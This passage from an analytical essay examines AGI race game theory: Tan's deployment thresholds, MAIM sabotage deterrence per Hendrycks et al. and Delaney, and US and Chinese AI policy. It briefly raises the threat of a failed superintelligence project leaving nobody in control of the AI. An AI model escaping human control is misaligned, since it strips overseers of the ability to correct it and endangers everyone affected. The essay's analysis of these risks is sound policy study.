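The prize now has to be worth only 2 if π is 0.5, or 10 if it is 0.1. When π is 0.5 and the prize is worth between 2 and 102, a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A larger D widens it by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one. The Lowy Institute commentary that described the race as a sprint makes the point more simply. Nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might if the prize were the world.

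Everything here depends on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that it deploys with probability w if the state waits, and that otherwise the status quo continues. The condition becomes

V > (I + (1 − w)(1 − π)D) ÷ π

| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Prize needed if π = 0.5 | Prize needed if π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 910 |
| 50% | 52 | 460 |
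| 90% | 12 | 100 |
| 99% | 3 | 19 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 |

The top row is the nuclear threshold and the bottom row is Tan's AI threshold. The rows differ in what a government believes about its rival, so the result doesn't come from anything special about AI. A government that was certain of an imminent nuclear attack would face much the same calculation as in the bottom row, which is why vulnerable bombers and missiles were so dangerous. At 90% certainty, the damage matters again, and doubling D to 200 raises the required prize from 12 to 22.

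Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, when each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race and a large enough risk of catastrophe makes mutual restraint stable. *Against racing to AGI* offers the better objection, that a state can't plausibly be certain what its rival will do and that its own behaviour affects the rival's choice. A government that races because it expects its rival to race gives the rival a reason to race.

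Still, a little distrust can be enough to start a race. The same paper illustrates the case for racing with a payoff of 3 each if both states hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a state that races alone while the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. If the risk of catastrophe cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, a state does better to hold back when its rival holds back, but racing is still better if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will race.

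Tan describes the loser as losing its sovereignty, but in the model a state that waited gets 0 if the rival's AGI works, the same as in the status quo. In this respect the model understates the fear of losing. If domination by the rival instead has a payoff of −50, and the rival has an even chance of deploying, the prize needed at π = 0.5 falls from 52 to 27.

Tan shows that a state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, and that this reason grows with the size of the possible catastrophe. If a state puts its own chance of safe deployment at 50% and its rival's at 40%, and is certain that the rival will deploy, it should go ahead even if the prize is worthless. If those estimates were reversed, it would need a prize of 27.5, but governments rarely consider themselves the less careful side.

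Tan proposes, among other remedies, sharing the prize. If the follower receives a share S, the threshold becomes I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π). A quarter share raises the threshold only from 2 to 4 when π is 0.5, and it takes a share of about 49.5% to match what would be best for both states together. Tan also considers inspections, which would let a state see that its rival isn't close to AGI and stop hurrying. But he warns that when AGI is close, inspections would show the state that is behind how little time it has left, and it might deploy something unsafe.

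### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Since a full-scale war against a nuclear-armed leader would be disastrous, a follower might attack the leader's AI instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's rush to superintelligence threatens other states because success would put them at the winner's mercy and failure could leave nobody in control of the AI. States would therefore threaten to sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres.

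"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that AI superpowers can already deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage, because large data centres are easy to sabotage. It cites Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and American officials who seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. These precedents also weaken the argument, because neither attack took place. The United States let its worst enemies become nuclear powers when it was far stronger than they were, whereas a follower considering sabotage would be the weaker side.

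Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. First, China must expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney thinks is 70% likely. Second, China must do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, which is 60% likely if the first step holds. Third, the United States must back down instead of risking a world war, which Delaney also puts at 60%. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and raising each to 80% would double the result to 51%.

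Critics question both steps. On the first, China might not see the danger in time, since many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. It might also trust its nuclear arsenal to protect it. On the second, China would have reason to fear retaliation for an attack on American soil, and might prefer to copy American models and stay close behind.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is a definite event, but a company can gradually add chips and lengthen training runs without crossing an obvious line. Delaney answers that ambiguity can deter too. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably take more liberties if it knew there would be no response. Saboteurs could also start with small attacks to show what they won't tolerate.

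The third step is the hardest to judge. The United States might move its data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Delaney replies that this would take time, and delay is what China wants. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, so a six-month delay would close most of the gap. But then China could overtake a rival it had just attacked, which would give Washington strong reason to retaliate. Delaney thinks the United States would be more likely to accept sabotage if China agreed to limit its own AI, so sabotage would work best as a way to force a mutual slowdown.

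The United States could try to remove the motive by promising not to abuse its power. Delaney suggests an unusual commitment, in which it would train American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. He also points out that even if the United States could dominate China, it might not be able to do so without serious losses, and a leader enjoying explosive growth might not think a confrontation was worth the trouble. That might reassure China somewhat, but its safety would depend on the leader's calculations and not on its own strength.

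To keep the arrangement stable, the leader has to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people, and letting rivals see what goes on inside. Delaney adds that anyone who favours MAIM should not want American labs to have the strongest possible cybersecurity. The superpowers similarly agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each would stay exposed to the other's retaliation. But that sacrifice was small, because missile defences barely worked then. Weak cybersecurity at an AI lab would be a much larger sacrifice, because it would also help criminals and other governments steal the lab's models.

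MAIM also deters less strongly than nuclear retaliation. A government that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, while one whose data centre burns down loses money and time and can try again. The threat has to remain credible for as long as anybody might build superintelligence, and each attack carries some risk of a wider war. If each attack had a 3% chance of starting one, ten attacks would carry a risk of about 26%.

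### What governments say they want

American policy became more openly concerned with relative position in 2022. In a speech that September, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies. He said this was no longer enough, and that for advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". In October the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

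US controls on chip exports to China gave up sales that would have enriched both countries, as Grieco's formula predicts when k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, is large. They also changed what China could expect. A follower has a stable, if inferior, place when the leader wants to stay two generations ahead, but not when the leader wants the largest possible gap and has no point at which it plans to stop.

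The Trump administration has continued to talk about winning the AI race, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies do so, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, economic historians' term for industrialising countries pulling away from the rest of the world. It says the administration is laying the groundwork for "American AI dominance", partly through technology exports.

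History is unlikely to reassure a state that is falling behind, because after the first divergence industrial powers colonised much of Africa and Asia and forced unequal treaties on China. US exports give other countries some of the benefits but no control, though they might still make American dominance easier to accept.

China's official plans put more weight on using AI. Its 2017 development plan set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, but the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In July 2025, China also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI.

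If these plans reflect what Chinese leaders want, the chance that China would deploy an unsafe AGI just to be first is well below 100%, and the most alarming row of the table above doesn't apply. But the plans might not reflect what they want, since governments don't usually announce secret programmes and a state that is behind has an interest in praising cooperation. American officials also have to consider how Chinese leaders would behave if they came to believe that the United States was about to get a decisive lead, and they can't learn that from published plans.

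In the United States, some of the pressure to slow down now comes from the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would make frontier labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies write rules in their own favour.

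How much waiting shortens the American lead depends on what the labs do in the meantime. If their progress stopped for 90 days while Chinese developers carried on, a seven-month lead would shrink to about four months after one wait and one month after two. But the labs would keep working with their older models, so they would lose less of the lead. The loss would grow as AI did more of the research, because the new model's help would matter more.

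A lead therefore gives the leader time to be careful, if it is willing to give up some of the lead. The United States could try to gain more time by tightening its chip controls. But China can't easily tell whether a rival is slowing it down for safety or to dominate it, and the more it suspected domination, the stronger its reasons would be to race or turn to sabotage.
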